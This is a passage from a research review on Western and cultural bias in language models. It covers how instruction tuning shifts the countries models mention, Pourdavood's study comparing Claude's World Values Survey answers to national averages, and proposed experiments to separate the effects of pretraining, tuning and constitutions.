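| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 31 | 37 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.81 | – | 0.63 | 39 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | – | 0.66 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.66 | – | 0.60 | 27 | 18 |
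| Gemma-2-27B | 0.77 | – | 0.73 | 29 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.70 | – | 0.71 | 24 | 33 |

The conversion raises the number of places mentioned to the power of the normalized entropy. The base version of OLMo-2-7B mentioned 102 places and had a normalized entropy of 0.84, and 102 to the power 0.84 is about 49. The conversion matters because normalized entropy adjusts for the number of places, which usually rose with tuning, so a model can mention many more places after tuning and still get a lower score.

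Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that entropy fell in all models after tuning, but it rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B. The answers of Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-2-32B also became more varied when measured in equivalent places. Tuning made most, but not all, of the models concentrate on fewer countries.

Tuning also did not consistently push the models towards the West. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, while mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four. On average, Japan's share of the mentions of 12 major countries rose from 15% to 33%, while the American share rose only from 31% to 33%. In Qwen2.5-7B, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310. Two models from the same institute also differed. After tuning, OLMo-2-7B's mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 566, while OLMo-3-7B's mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 478 and its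 mentions of the United States fell slightly.

These comparisons are less controlled than LocQA's because the base and tuned versions received different prompts. The tuned models got only the question, while the base models also got sample answers naming particular countries, and the researchers discarded any answer that repeated one of those countries. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave no usable answer to 783 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the tuned version. Japan and the United States remained prominent when three tuned OLMo models got the base models' prompt, which makes it less likely that the prompt alone explains the difference, but nobody ran the same check on the other model families.

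### Does a written constitution fix one culture's values?

Developers can also introduce a preference for Western culture through the principles they train a model to follow. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a written set of principles that a model uses to evaluate and revise its own answers. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested whether the trained model reflects the values of one culture.

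Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagree on them, and asked each one five times. The answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answers were outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. For example, Claude always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02.

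Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds. That is true only of national averages, and a model can fall outside their range just by always choosing the end of the scale, as on the cultural map. Claude did this in nine of the ten examples Pourdavood tabulates. The tenth, on income equality, is more striking because Claude answered 2, which is not the end of the scale, and the national averages ran from 4.4 to 9.4.

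The study also turned each survey question into a request for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Claude answered all 55 requests first with no country named, then with the phrase "I'm writing to you from" followed by each of 12 countries. Another copy of Claude rated the values in the advice. Naming the country shifted the ratings by only 0.11 standard deviations on average, about half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Three quarters of the ratings didn't change. Of the 138 that did, 60% moved towards the named country's survey average.

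The tone varied more by topic than by country. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of its answers about gender and family, but only 13% of those about contested moral questions such as abortion. It left the matter to the user's culture or values in 3.5% of all answers.

Pourdavood argues that the constitution creates a "value floor" that users can't shift. Its principles include choosing the response that is "least discriminatory", and a model that applies such wording consistently will score at the end of a scale. Pourdavood removed the system prompt (the instructions that precede the question) to check that it had not caused the result. Refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but Claude's remaining answers were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave very similar answers.

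These checks show that the values are part of the trained model, but not that they come from the constitution. Testing whether they come from the constitution would require a version of the same model trained without it, or at least the base model, and Pourdavood had access to neither. Pourdavood acknowledges that the pretraining text and other parts of training may contribute to the values.

Results from other developers' models give further reason for doubt. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, four of these models also rated homosexuality 10 every time, even though Anthropic's constitution had no part in their training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, often changed its answer when the wording changed. Pourdavood could not have seen such changes, because the repeated survey questions all used the same wording.

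The constitution has also changed since the two models in Pourdavood's study came out in 2025. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), Anthropic published a 79-page version in January 2026 that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, not just what it should do. *Living constitutions* (2026) criticizes the new version for relying less on widely recognized outside sources and more on its own ethical reasoning, and for being harder to adapt piece by piece. It proposes that countries write their own constitutions, and sketches a Danish one based on existing laws and traditions. Its argument is about legitimacy and doesn't show whether the new text changed Claude's answers.

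A direct test would be to train copies of one base model with different constitutions, for example a Danish and an Indonesian one, and keep everything else the same. If both copies still answered like Germans, the constitution would not be the main cause.

### What a change after tuning implies

There is good evidence that the preference for Western culture begins in pretraining. The links that Li and colleagues traced with MEMOed came from a base model, and the base models tested in CROQ already mentioned the United States more than any other country on average. There is also fairly strong evidence that later training changes this preference, but the evidence on whether it pushes models towards the West in particular is weaker.

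If a model's preference for Western answers grows after tuning, the frequency of phrases in the pretraining text can't fully explain it, because the base and tuned models share that text. Suppose a base model's odds of giving an American answer instead of a local one are 2 to 1, and tuning raises them to 4 to 1. Phrase frequency might explain the original odds, but something else must explain why they doubled.

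Tuning can make a model favor American answers more strongly without teaching it a new preference, because it can make the model more certain of whichever answers were already most probable. If tuning squares all the probabilities and rescales them, an American answer that was twice as likely as the alternative becomes four times as likely, even if the tuning data never mentions the United States. Pretraining frequency would still determine which answer the model favors, and tuning would only amplify that preference.

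A tester can check whether tuning only amplified existing preferences by comparing, question by question, the probabilities of the same answers before and after tuning. Amplification widens every lead but never changes which answer is ahead. If an Egyptian answer is most probable before tuning and an American one is most probable after, tuning must have done more than amplify. Totals over many questions can't show this, because amplifying many narrow Japanese leads could put Japan ahead of the United States overall without changing the most probable answer to any question.

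Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms of English are more common in tuning data too. Tuning could therefore strengthen a model's American lean for the same reason as pretraining, because the model sees more American examples. The jump in mentions of China in Qwen2.5-7B would make sense if Alibaba's tuning data contained many Chinese examples, but that is a guess. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues attribute the concentration they found to the fine-tuning data, but they did not count the countries in it.

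OLMo would be a good model for testing this, since the Allen Institute also publishes its tuning data. Researchers could count how often each country appears in the example answers, balance the counts, and tune the same base model again. If the lean toward Western culture added by tuning disappeared, the uneven counts would be the likely cause. If it remained, researchers could then check the ratings that people or other models gave to competing answers, since raters may prefer an American answer even when the examples are balanced.
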